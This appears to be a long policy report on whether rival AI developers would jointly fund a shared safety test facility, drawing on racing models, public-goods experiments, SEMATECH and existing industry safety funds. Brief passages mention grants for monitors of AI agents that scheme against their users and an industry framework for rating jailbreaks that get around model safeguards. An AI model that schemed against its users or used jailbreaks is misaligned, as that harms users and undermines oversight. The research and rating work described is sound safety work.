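The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Participants who had just played safe were less likely to choose unsafe development when they were ahead, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Participants who had just chosen unsafe development were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything both players did earlier.

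The first pattern suggests that one developer's withdrawal from a fund might lead others to withdraw. But the experiment had no common fund, and a safe choice protected only the person who made it, so the results can't show how often rivals would fund a facility or which rules would help. Every participant also faced a competitor, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people choose less safely than they would have alone.

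The experiment also can't give a value for L, because few markets reward a small lead as heavily as it did. Finishing half a step ahead was enough to win the whole prize, which was worth about five times the most that anyone could earn from the rounds of an average race.

A two-person race also can't show what happens when one of five players withdraws and the other four carry on. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the game with up to five players, but they were language models, so the results can't replace evidence about companies. Unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with the number of players, and some models that could recall the rules couldn't keep track of the race.

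### When firms race and when they hold back

A shared facility might also change how fast developers choose to go. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0, a full stop, and 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety do the firms face a risk of disaster, which is the same for both and would permanently end their profits.

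Fudenberg and Koh model firms whose profits grow with their own capability at rate α and shrink with their rival's at a smaller rate β. They compare two strategies. Firms that race always go at full speed. Firms that pace themselves advance together at the speed of safety, and if one gets ahead, it may stop and let the other catch up.

In the simplest case, the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth the danger even for the two firms jointly, and no promise to pace can last. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival won't. When λ is between the two thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria.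 The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.7.

| Speed of safety (g) | Pacing becomes possible at λ of | Racing stops being an equilibrium above λ of | Result at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Pacing |

Faster safety progress favors restraint because a firm that waits for safety to catch up gives up less growth. But if the danger starts at zero and rises in proportion to the firms' lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In the middle row, the firms face much the same coordination problem as players in a threshold game.

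Nobody in this model pays for safety research, because g is set outside the model. A joint fund that raised g could help make restraint possible, though this is an inference. The fund would also have to speed up safety work noticeably across the industry, which one test facility may not do.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a less encouraging answer. He models three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, and he assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a published scenario. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the developers kept to their original speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. In the model, however, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent.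 Across a range of such improvements in safety research, the developers' extra speed cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The two models give different results mainly because they differ in how firms can respond to each other. Gan's developers each choose one research share and keep it, so none can reward a rival for slowing down or retaliate when it speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do either immediately. Real companies fall in between, because they respond to rivals but often learn about a rival's new AI model months after training began.

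Fudenberg and Koh also examine that delay. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, the firm can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. A joint test facility that saw models before release might do the same, if the developers let it report how capable the models were. The facility would then support restraint even if its research did little to speed up safety.

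### Whether competition always works against safety

In Gan's main calculation, risk rises with the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same when firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

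A developer that asks for common rules while it races may be sincere, since it could prefer that everyone slow down and still lose by slowing down alone.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, the model implies that a firm that credibly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too. If so, the rivalry loss overstates what a firm would lose by paying, because rivals wouldn't take full advantage of its slower pace. An irreversible payment into a safety fund could serve as such a commitment.

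Gan's calculations suggest that is a weak basis for a fund. In his model, whether rivals slow down or speed up when one developer holds back depends on the size of the prize for winning relative to what every surviving developer keeps. With his main numbers, they hardly respond to a small change. When one developer cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The resulting fall in risk is 27 percent of what it would be if the same limit applied to all three.

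Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows that competition can also increase spending on safety. In his model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Each agency bears the cost of its chatbot's bad advice. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from the others. Agencies therefore tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, although very strong competition can leave them with less money to invest.

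In the running example, such spending would have a negative L, because a company gains an advantage over its rivals by paying more than they do. But this applies only to safety that a company keeps to itself, and the test facility would help payers and free-riders alike.

The five developers also resemble Tsoy's supplier more than his travel agencies, and the supplier may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every customer, but it can't recover the full value through its fees. The customers would pay it to do more, but each bargains over its fee separately, so they don't reach such a deal. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are a major reason to build a joint facility. His result gives some grounds for leaving ordinary product safety to the market, but little reason to expect rivals to fund shared work.

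### Penalties that members can remove

A contract could fine members that don't pay. In *Why feed the Leviathan?* (2007), Guillen, Schwieren and Staffiero tested penalties in a 14-round threshold game. Some groups never had penalties. Others had a central penalty system for seven rounds, after which it either ended automatically or was put to a vote. Every group that voted chose to remove it.

After the penalties ended, most groups kept cooperating, and contributions stayed far higher than in groups that had never had penalties. A threshold may help explain this. Once a group has found a split in which every payment is needed to reach the threshold, each member has a selfish reason to keep paying even without penalties.

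People sometimes vote for penalties. In *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups playing a game without a threshold designed their own penalties, which were popular and efficient when they carried no up-front cost. Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia let people move between two groups and vote on penalties. Over time, participants tended to vote for penalties, and fewer people moved than in a version where only one group had penalties and nobody could vote. Without a threshold, the incentive to free-ride returns as soon as penalties end, which would give people more reason to keep them.

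For the test facility, this suggests strict penalties in the first years, followed by a vote on whether to keep them. But players in the threshold experiment weren't trying to overtake rivals. If four developers can keep the facility running without the fifth paying, any one of them still gains by leaving once the penalties end, however well the group has cooperated until then.

The fine also has to be large enough to remove the gain from free-riding. In the four-payer example, a free-rider ends up with $350 million, but would end up with $100 million if it joined as a fifth payer. A $100 million fine closes that gap if the fund divides the money among the four payers. Each payer gets back $25 million, so all five developers have spent $100 million each and none has gained on the others. The $100 million figure holds for any L. If the fine went to the government instead, it would have to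 be about $114 million, because the four payers would still have spent $125 million each.

A contract can impose such a fine only on companies that have signed it, so penalties are better at keeping members from leaving than at getting other developers to join.

### Shutting out developers that don't pay

The fund could instead let only payers use the facility. Without rivalry, this was enough to make an outsider join in the earlier example, because it would gain $100 million by paying but only $80 million by staying out.

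With L = 1.2, the outsider also gains $150 million from spending nothing while four rivals spend $125 million each. It ends up with $230 million and stays out. Exclusion would make it join only if L were below 0.16. Even if the outsider got no benefit from the facility, L would have to be below 0.8 for it to join.

An offer to let outsiders in later has the same problem. The outsider would gain another $120 million from using the facility, but its entry fee would go to its rivals and shrink its lead over them, so it would pay at most $48 million, less than half an original share. A low entry fee would also encourage developers to wait, so the fund should charge latecomers at least a full share and expect some to refuse.

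Exclusion would work better if membership helped a company win business. If banks and hospitals bought only models that the joint facility had tested, a developer without access would lose customers, and that loss could outweigh its lead. Membership would then resemble the private safety spending in Tsoy's model, but this arrangement would also increase the risk of a boycott claim.

### Staged payments and exit fees

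When a fund can't return a contribution, paying in stages can partly replace a refund because it limits how much a developer's rivals can lose at once.

Suppose all five developers must contribute, nothing is refundable, and each pays $50 million this year and $50 million next year. If one developer withholds its first payment, its rivals waste $50 million each, and their loss is worth $60 million to it. It gains $100 million by paying both installments, so it does better by paying. When each developer had to pay the whole $100 million at once, it did better by letting the project fail. With L = 1.2, a developer does better by paying if the first installment is below about $83 million.

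The risk of withdrawal shifts to the second year. By then the group has spent $250 million, and if one developer leaves, the other four could finish the facility by paying $62.5 million each. They would still prefer that to losing the facility, so their threat to stop if anyone leaves is no longer credible. A developer that expects them to continue can leave, save its $50 million, and gain a competitive advantage worth another $75 million.

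An exit fee can remove this temptation if it equals what the leaver still owes and goes to the remaining members. Here the fee would be $50 million. The four remaining members would get $12.5 million each, and all five would again have spent the same amount. With a slightly higher fee, leaving would cost more than staying.

High exit fees may discourage developers from joining, because a company can't be sure the facility will still be useful in two years. The contract could waive the fee under conditions set in advance, such as a large rise in the estimated cost or a decision by most members to stop. A developer that leaves because it has found a better use for its money should still pay.

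Paying in installments also lets developers see whether the others keep their word. Participants in the race experiment seemed to copy each other's unsafe choices. If companies do the same, one missed installment might lead others to stop paying, much as one stubborn member could hold back a group in the experiment by Kurzban and colleagues. The fund should therefore hold each installment in escrow until all five developers have paid.

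None of the experiments described here tested exit fees among competitors, so the case for them depends on the arithmetic.

### Making membership compulsory through insurance

If a law makes every developer pay, none can gain an advantage by refusing. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring developers to buy insurance against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. He favors a single specialized insurer for the few leading companies, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), but doesn't expect one to appear without government action. Under his proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned.

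An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent one. Trout lists ways insurers have done this in other industries, including charging riskier customers more, inspecting them, refusing cover to those that ignore safety rules and paying for safety research. A mutual could therefore use its premiums to build the test facility. If each developer's premiums included $100 million for the facility, all five would spend the same amount, and the rivalry loss would be zero for any L.

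The developers would still have to decide whether to build the facility, but they would vote as owners on a common budget. A developer that voted against the facility couldn't keep its $100 million and let the others pay. Since each gains $100 million if the vote passes, each has a reason to vote yes.

If premiums were based on risk, rivalry could even encourage safety. A developer with better safeguards would pay less and have more left to spend than its competitors. But the insurer would have to judge which developers are safer, and it has very little experience of AI catastrophes on which to base that judgment.

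Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout argues that it reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance. A single mutual wouldn't have to compete for customers, but the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it and might vote for lenient inspections and low premiums. Five developers also couldn't insure one another against a disaster that ruined them all, so the mutual would help with such risks mainly by preventing them.

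Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, although he says the company didn't fund the research. His argument draws on other industries, so it shows that insurers can reduce harm under some conditions, but not that they would do so in AI.

A national law would also not cover developers abroad. With L = 1.2, if a sixth company based abroad benefited from the facility without paying, each of the five would still gain $76 million, but the sixth would gain $320 million. The five would then have good reason to press their government for an agreement that covered the sixth.

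## What happened when people and companies outside the laboratory faced the same choice

Most of the evidence on threshold funds comes from students who played for small sums. But an electricity company has asked its customers to fund renewable power under rules much like those of a laboratory game, and rival chip makers have jointly paid for a research center. The customers and chip makers were making real spending decisions, although it is harder to tell what caused the results than in an experiment.

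### How a company differs from a student

An executive deciding whether to spend $100 million on the test facility differs from a student with ten tokens in several ways. The student column describes the sessions run by Cadsby and Maynes, and the last column contains inferences.

| | Student in a laboratory | AI developer | Likely effect on joint funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | About C$28 for a session | $100 million | Unclear |
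| Who decides | One person, in private | Executives who answer to a board and shareholders | Less giving out of goodwill |
| Time | 14 or 25 rounds in 90 minutes, with the end announced in advance | Years, with no fixed end | More reason to protect a reputation |
| Contracts | None | Courts can enforce them | Promises are safer to rely on |
| Competition | Another player's gain costs nothing | A rival's gain can cost customers | More free-riding and withdrawal |
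| Value of the good | Printed in the instructions | A guess | More argument over who should pay |

Larger stakes could make developers more or less likely to contribute than students in an experiment. A board will study a $100 million payment far more closely than a student studies a token, so a developer is less likely to overlook that its payment is pivotal. But a chief executive would struggle to justify a $100 million gift to shareholders, while a student can give away a few dollars just because it feels good to help.

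Group size is a much closer match. Many laboratory groups had five or ten members, and only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models.

### Nurses and business students

The equilibrium a group reaches can depend on the kind of people in it. Cadsby and Maynes (1998), in *Choosing Between a Socially Efficient and Free-Riding Equilibrium*, had six groups of nurses and six groups of economics and business students play the same threshold game. The students' contributions fell steadily towards zero. The nurses contributed far more, and their totals fluctuated around the threshold.

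Economics and business students had already cooperated less than other people in games where free-riding was the only equilibrium. The threshold game also had an equilibrium that left everyone better off, but the students still ended up at the worse one.

This casts some doubt on the low success rates in other experiments. In Cadsby and Maynes's larger study, all the participants were economics and business students. When they could give any amount towards a 50-token threshold and got no refund, their groups succeeded in only 58 of 289 rounds. With a full refund, they succeeded in 38 of 100. Nurses might have done better under either rule.

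The implications for AI companies are less clear. Many executives have business training, and their job is to look after their company's money, which suggests that they would behave more like the students. But nurses also differ from students in age, income and work experience, and any of these could explain the gap. People who choose to study business may have been more selfish before they started, in which case the training did not cause the difference. The sample was also small, with six groups of each kind.

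If the difference does come from people's outlook, it might matter whom each developer sends to negotiate. Safety researchers might find a workable split sooner than finance directors would, although the finance directors would still have to approve the payment.

### A target and a refund for green electricity

*The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Rose, Clark and colleagues, 1999) paired a classroom experiment on 100 students with a test on electricity customers. Niagara Mohawk, a power company in New York State, wanted to raise $864,000 for a project that would supply renewable electricity to 1,200 homes and plant 50,000 trees. Customers could join for $6 a month, so the company needed about 12,000 customers, or 1 percent of the total, to pay for a year. It promised a full refund if too few joined, and more homes or trees if money was left over.

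The researchers tried to phone 206 households in the Buffalo area and reached 179. Of these, 142 completed the interview, and 29 of those 142 (20.4 percent) signed up. Counting everyone who refused or couldn't finish the interview as a "no" lowers the rate to 16.2 percent. The callers gave Niagara Mohawk the names of those who signed up to enroll them in the program, so this was more than an opinion poll. But customers could cancel at any time, and the company ran into financial trouble and suspended the program before collecting any money.

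Two smaller programs did better. In Traverse City, Michigan, 200 customers met the target by agreeing to pay an average of about $7.58 a month for a windmill, and only about 5 percent of those who had signed up backed out. Fort Collins, Colorado, signed up enough customers at about $10 a month to fund two wind turbines.

Rose and colleagues think that the target and refund helped. They cite another study in which 5.6 to 10 percent of fully informed customers joined programs that relied on ordinary donations. But that study covered different people and programs, and the Buffalo callers made everyone the same offer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the funding rules from the effect of a persuasive phone call. None of the 142 people interviewed remembered hearing of the program before, and fewer than 3.3 percent of customers had joined in response to leaflets and notices sent with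 their bills.

A success among a million customers is weak evidence for a group of five companies. Niagara Mohawk's program would have raised 20 times its target if 20 percent of customers had joined, but a test facility that needed all five developers would fail if one refused.

However, if all five equal shares were required, every developer would know that its payment was pivotal, which would give it a reason to pay that electricity customers lack. In the classroom experiment, which needed 40 contributors, Rose and colleagues asked the students how many others they thought had joined. Nobody answered 39, the only number that would have made the student's own payment pivotal.

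### Rival chip makers build a research center

SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, is a closer precedent. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed it in 1987 and 1988 after losing much of their market to Japanese competitors. Together they had about 80 percent of US chip-making capacity.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal spending for Congress, followed SEMATECH closely because the Defense Department was paying up to half of the consortium's budget of about $200 million a year. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), members had contributed $393 million by the end of 1991, or just under $100 million a year.

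Most of SEMATECH's research could have been done on a larger or smaller scale, so its factory was the nearest thing to a threshold. The consortium spent $177 million on a plant for making experimental chips, a utility building and renovated offices. By 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of the plant's capacity, because in 1989 it had moved money towards helping makers of chip-making equipment. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) concludes that studying the industry more carefully at the start might have led to a cheaper plant, built to test single machines instead of a whole production line. The engineers who price the AI test facility should therefore also find out which parts the developers would use.

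Members paid according to their chip sales or purchases, generally between $1 million and $15 million a year, and each had one vote on the board. NCR, for example, paid about 1 percent of its chip sales, out of the 12 percent it spent on research and development. Because of the $1 million minimum, a small company could pay a larger fraction of its sales than a large one.

That minimum kept some companies out. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that hadn't joined, and most said they were too small to afford it. A free-riding company might well have given the same answer. But the ten companies generally reported little or no benefit from the research, so they don't seem to have gained much by staying out.

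### What it cost to stay out

SEMATECH tried to discourage free-riding in two ways. A company that joined late had to pay "back dues" for every year since the consortium began, so it couldn't save money by waiting to see whether the project worked. Members also had a one-year exclusive right to buy any equipment that SEMATECH had helped develop.

SEMATECH dropped the second rule in 1991 because the equipment makers needed customers around the world to survive. It let them sell to anyone as soon as a product was ready, and members kept only the right to order and receive it first. The head of VLSI Research, a firm that monitored the industry, warned that the consortium would have a free-rider problem unless members got something that others didn't.

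The same conflict could arise at the AI test facility. If it paid outside firms to develop evaluation tools, those firms would want to sell them to every AI company, and safety would improve if they did. But each sale to a developer that hadn't helped fund the facility would give developers less reason to fund it.

The back dues may have discouraged companies from joining. The board agreed in principle to drop them after 1992, but it hadn't changed the contract because no company was seriously applying. Flamm and Wang report in *SEMATECH Revisited* that SEMATECH also turned away one company that was willing to pay. NEC, a Japanese firm with a plant in the United States, tried to join in 1988, but the consortium admitted only American companies.

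### Who left, and why

Three members withdrew in 1992, including LSI Logic and Micron. LSI Logic and another member, Harris, told GAO that they hadn't received the returns they expected. Both had joined for help with manufacturing methods and were less interested in next-generation equipment, which had become the priority in 1989.

That shift also made free-riding more attractive. Better manufacturing methods mainly help the companies that learn them, but a company that left could still buy the better machines, like any other customer. LSI Logic therefore had both its disappointment and ordinary self-interest as reasons to leave, and it is impossible to tell from GAO's interviews which mattered more.

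Some companies that left SEMATECH later rejoined. Notices list Micron (Federal Register, 2013) and LSI (Federal Register, 2015) as withdrawing, so both must have come back after leaving earlier.

In 1998 Motorola gave SEMATECH the required two years' notice and said it would leave unless the research moved closer to its own interests, according to Tech Monitor. Motorola had 20 staff at the site and was paying $20 million a year, so the notice period worked much like a $40 million exit fee. It also gave the other members time either to meet Motorola's demands or to replace its money.

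Other companies ran short of cash. Samsung and LG left a related program on larger silicon wafers, and a program manager quoted in Semiconductor Digest said they would otherwise have taken part. A contract for the test facility would need to cover all of these situations. A fee for leaving early might keep in a developer that wanted to free-ride, but it would recover little from one that had run out of money.

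### Members who could not say what they had gained

In the running example, every developer knows that the facility is worth $200 million to it, but SEMATECH's members were unsure what they had gained even after paying for almost five years. When GAO asked 13 of them about their overall return, six said they were breaking even or better, two said they had first reached that point in 1991, and two were disappointed. The other three, including Intel, gave examples of benefits but no overall answer.

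One member explained that it was hard to put a figure on better relations with suppliers, or on keeping an important American supplier in business. The value of a safety facility would be even harder to measure, because its main benefit would be the accidents it prevented. Developers would have trouble telling a bad investment from a good one, and a new chief executive looking for savings could easily argue that the facility had achieved nothing.

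AT&T and Texas Instruments were members for about four years before they broke even in any single year, so a review after two years would have made their membership look like a mistake. A fund that lets developers reconsider every year should therefore give them an earlier measure of its progress, such as the number of flaws it has found.

### Whether public money made the difference

DARPA, the defense research agency that supplied the federal money, told GAO that the money had been critical in 1987, when many experts thought the companies couldn't cooperate. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible.

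If a government paid half the cost of the test facility, each developer's share would fall from $100 million to $50 million. If all five had to pay and there was no refund, each would need to be 71 percent sure that each rival would pay, instead of 84 percent. The match would also remove a strong rival's reason to let the project fail. With a rivalry loss of L = 1.2, a pivotal developer would pay if the facility were worth more than $110 million to it, rather than $220 million.

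SEMATECH members' statements about public money poorly predicted their behavior. In 1992 GAO asked whether they would pay more if the government cut its contribution from $100 million to $80 million a year. Ten of the twelve remaining members said or indicated that they wouldn't. Federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, and Flamm and Wang report that the members later paid more than they had before.

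The members had good reason to say no in 1992, since saying yes would have given Congress a reason to cut the grant. AI developers would have the same incentive if they were asked whether they would fund a facility without public help.

Their later payments don't prove that the subsidy was unnecessary. By 1996 the members had built the plant and learned to work together, so they only had to keep the organization going. SEMATECH was also starting to bring in foreign companies, which could share the cost. Public money may therefore matter most for getting a facility open. If so, a government that doesn't want to pay forever could cover part of the construction cost and leave the running costs to the developers.

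The chip makers had a common competitor abroad, and their joint research was meant to make each of them more profitable. They cooperated without pressure from a disaster or a regulator. A safety facility would do less to raise AI developers' profits, so they might need a larger subsidy than the chip makers did, or a legal requirement.

### What happened to the members' own research

A joint fund could succeed and still leave companies doing less research themselves. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered whether SEMATECH raised its members' research spending by committing them to work that helps the whole industry, or lowered it by letting them share results instead of each doing the same work. They found that membership slightly reduced research spending relative to sales, and took this as evidence of sharing.

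Flamm and Wang tried to reproduce that result and found serious errors. One reported drop of 1.04 percentage points was only 0.01 when they reran the original data, although another estimate, a drop of about 1.5 points, held up. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample weren't directly involved in making or designing chips. When Flamm and Wang added more companies and data up to 1998, the estimates became too imprecise to settle the question. They conclude, with strong reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' own research somewhat.

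A fall in spending isn't necessarily a loss. Suppose each of the five AI developers spends $20 million a year on the same safety test. Sharing one $20 million test would save the industry $80 million and give everyone the same result. But five separate teams may catch mistakes that a single team would miss, so some duplication is worth paying for in safety work.

Shared work can also lead companies to do more research of their own. Flamm and Wang describe companies that must all complete the same early steps before starting their own projects. Suppose the early steps cost $50 million, and each AI developer could then build a safeguard for its own models that would cost $20 million and be worth $60 million to it. A developer working alone would spend $70 million to gain $60 million, so it wouldn't start. If five developers split the cost of the early steps equally, each would spend $30 million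 in total, and all five would go ahead.

A safety fund should therefore ask its members to report what they spend on their own safety work before and after they join. Otherwise a developer could pay $100 million into the fund, cut its own safety budget by the same amount and present the payment as new money.

### The attempts that leave no record

SEMATECH is easy to study because Congress paid for half of it and wanted regular reports. Companies that discuss a joint project and give up usually publish nothing, so the well-documented cases are mostly successes.

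Studying only the successes can make a feature look more important than it is. Suppose rival companies have tried to fund shared work 20 times and succeeded three times, with public money in all three successes. Someone who looked only at those three might conclude that public money was important, even if 15 of the 17 failures had it too.

US Memories is one documented failure from the same industry. In 1989 IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard and others backed the planned company, which would spend $1 billion making memory chips. Tech Monitor reported that chip users would own 70 percent of it and chip makers 30 percent. Users would receive chips in proportion to their investment and would have to buy a minimum number. These rules made it much harder for outsiders to free-ride than SEMATECH's did, but the company never built its plant. Excluding companies that don't pay is evidently not enough to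 get a project funded, though a single failure can't show what else was missing.

SEMATECH's success is just as hard to explain from one case, because its members had public money, a common foreign competitor and a 1984 law that reduced their antitrust risk at the same time. GAO found that American chip makers had stopped losing market share by 1992, but it couldn't say how much of this was due to SEMATECH and was uncertain whether the consortium's success could be repeated elsewhere.

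Joint ventures that want antitrust protection must disclose who has joined and who has left in notices published in the Federal Register. A researcher could use these notices to see which joint projects lost members and how quickly. But companies file them only after agreeing to work together, so the notices can't show how many groups never reached an agreement. That failure matters most for a fund that five AI developers have yet to start.

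## Judging the joint safety arrangements AI developers have made

AI developers have paid into two shared research funds since 2023, and in 2026 they made a series of joint promises about safety. These arrangements are much smaller or much vaguer than the $500 million test facility, but the questions used to judge whether five developers would fund the facility can also help readers judge what each arrangement can achieve.

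### Seven questions to ask

1. Is there a known funding target? If the target is uncertain, the range should be narrower than the good's value to one member.
2. Is the good worth enough to each payer? Without a refund, a strong rival needs a benefit of more than its share times 1 + L, not just more than its share.
3. Who pays, and how much?
4. What happens to a company's payment if the others hold back?
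5. Can the companies lawfully discuss the plan?
6. Can anyone check that each company has done its part?
7. What does a company lose by leaving?

The table applies these questions to six arrangements. The entries on benefit and legal risk are inferences.

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project | Planned standards body | White House Accord | Paris Call | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
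| Known target | No | No | Not announced | No | No | No |
| Enough benefit for the cost | Likely at this size | Likely at this size | Unknown without a price | Depends on how strictly signers comply | Likely, as it asks little | Likely |
| Named payers | Yes, but not their shares | Yes, with some sums undisclosed | Three founders, no fees announced | Each signer pays for its own controls | No shared cost | Each company acts for itself |
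| Refund or conditional pledge | None announced | None announced | None announced | None | None announced | None announced |
| Lawful communication | Low risk | Low risk | Some risk | Some risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Verification | Public list of grants | Public list of grants | Certified auditors planned | Outside auditor, no duty to publish | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Evaluators publish, with redactions |
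| Cost of leaving | Reputation | Reputation | Not set out | Reputation | Reputation | Reputation |

Of the six arrangements, only the two research funds have a joint budget. None is known to include a condition that a company pays or acts only if others do too, although the successful designs discussed earlier depend mainly on that condition.

### Two funds for research

The older fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum doesn't give each funder's share. If the four companies had supplied $10 million by themselves, they would have paid an average of $2.5 million each.

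The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects include tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and monitors for agents that scheme against their users. The Forum asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the grantees in December 2025.

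The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund until June 2025, when it announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over, which kept the grants going but means the companies' own industry body now manages money for independent research on their products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects and has announced no new contributions.

The second fund, the Alignment Project, is larger and is run by a government agency, the UK AI Security Institute, which launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government invited others to contribute grants, computing power or venture funding, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft joined in early 2026, when new contributions brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI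 gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft's contribution is undisclosed, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition*.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It said then that applications for a second round would open in the summer. But the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The change may have nothing to do with the companies, but it shows how little a one-off contribution secures, since no backer had promised money for a second year.

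### Why developers gave, and how little

Neither fund has a threshold. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant lets the existing program support more projects but doesn't influence which ones it picks. The average project received about £450,000, so OpenAI's money paid for roughly 12 more. Without that money, the other 48 or so could still have gone ahead.

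A developer that cared only about its own money would give nothing to a fund like that, so the companies must have had some other reason to contribute. They may want good ideas from outside, a better reputation or safer AI. The contributions were small enough that none of these motives had to be strong.

The lists of backers also suggest some free-riding. Google helped pay for the AI Safety Fund but isn't among the Alignment Project's backers, and neither Meta nor xAI appears on either list. All three can read whatever the researchers publish. But they may be paying for other outside research, so a company's absence from a list doesn't prove that it is free-riding.

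The two funds total about $46 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, and part of that money came from governments and philanthropists. The total is less than half of one developer's $100 million share of the test facility.

The sums look even smaller beside what the companies raise and spend. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. In September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, at least 4,000 times as much, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI expects to use up nearly $280 billion by the end of 2030, according to a headline on the page of a Chinese business news report, Yicai's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic的人工智能安全组织正在成形* (2026). If it spent that money evenly over five years, it would spend $7.5 million about every 70 minutes.

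The technology news site DIGIT called the whole £27 million "a rounding error" and asked how seriously the backers took the project. This is a fair comment on priorities, but AI companies spend most of their money on things like chips, and a mathematician can do useful work on a £50,000 grant. OpenAI also says it invests heavily in its own alignment research. It would be better to compare each company's outside grants with its internal safety budget. These contributions are too small to show whether a developer would pay $100 million towards the test facility.

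Developers cooperate more easily when the shared work needs little money and becomes more useful as rivals adopt it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale rates how much a jailbreak unlocks and how easily people could find and use it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the framework, which is open for public comment until December 21, 2026. A company gains little from a private scale because it can't compare its findings with anyone else's. Greed therefore gives companies little reason to free-ride, and they mainly have to agree on which scale to use.

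### A standards body with three founders

The arrangement closest to the test facility is still a plan. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for the United States to create an organization to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He wrote that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for skilled staff and the computing power that large-scale tests require. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

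Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Its enforcement powers were still undecided in late September, and the reports of the plan mention no budget or membership fees.

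The founders' model was FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But an AI company could save its fee by staying out, while a broker can't, because US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA.

That would be a serious problem if the body cost as much as the test facility. Even with a full refund, three founders would fund it alone only if the rivalry loss, L, were below 0.4, but they would pay at any value of L if all five developers had to pay. The founders therefore have good reason to make their fees conditional on other companies joining. A company such as Meta or xAI could then hold up the launch, and the founders would have to accept that risk or start with cheaper work that three members can fund alone.

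### Who writes the rules

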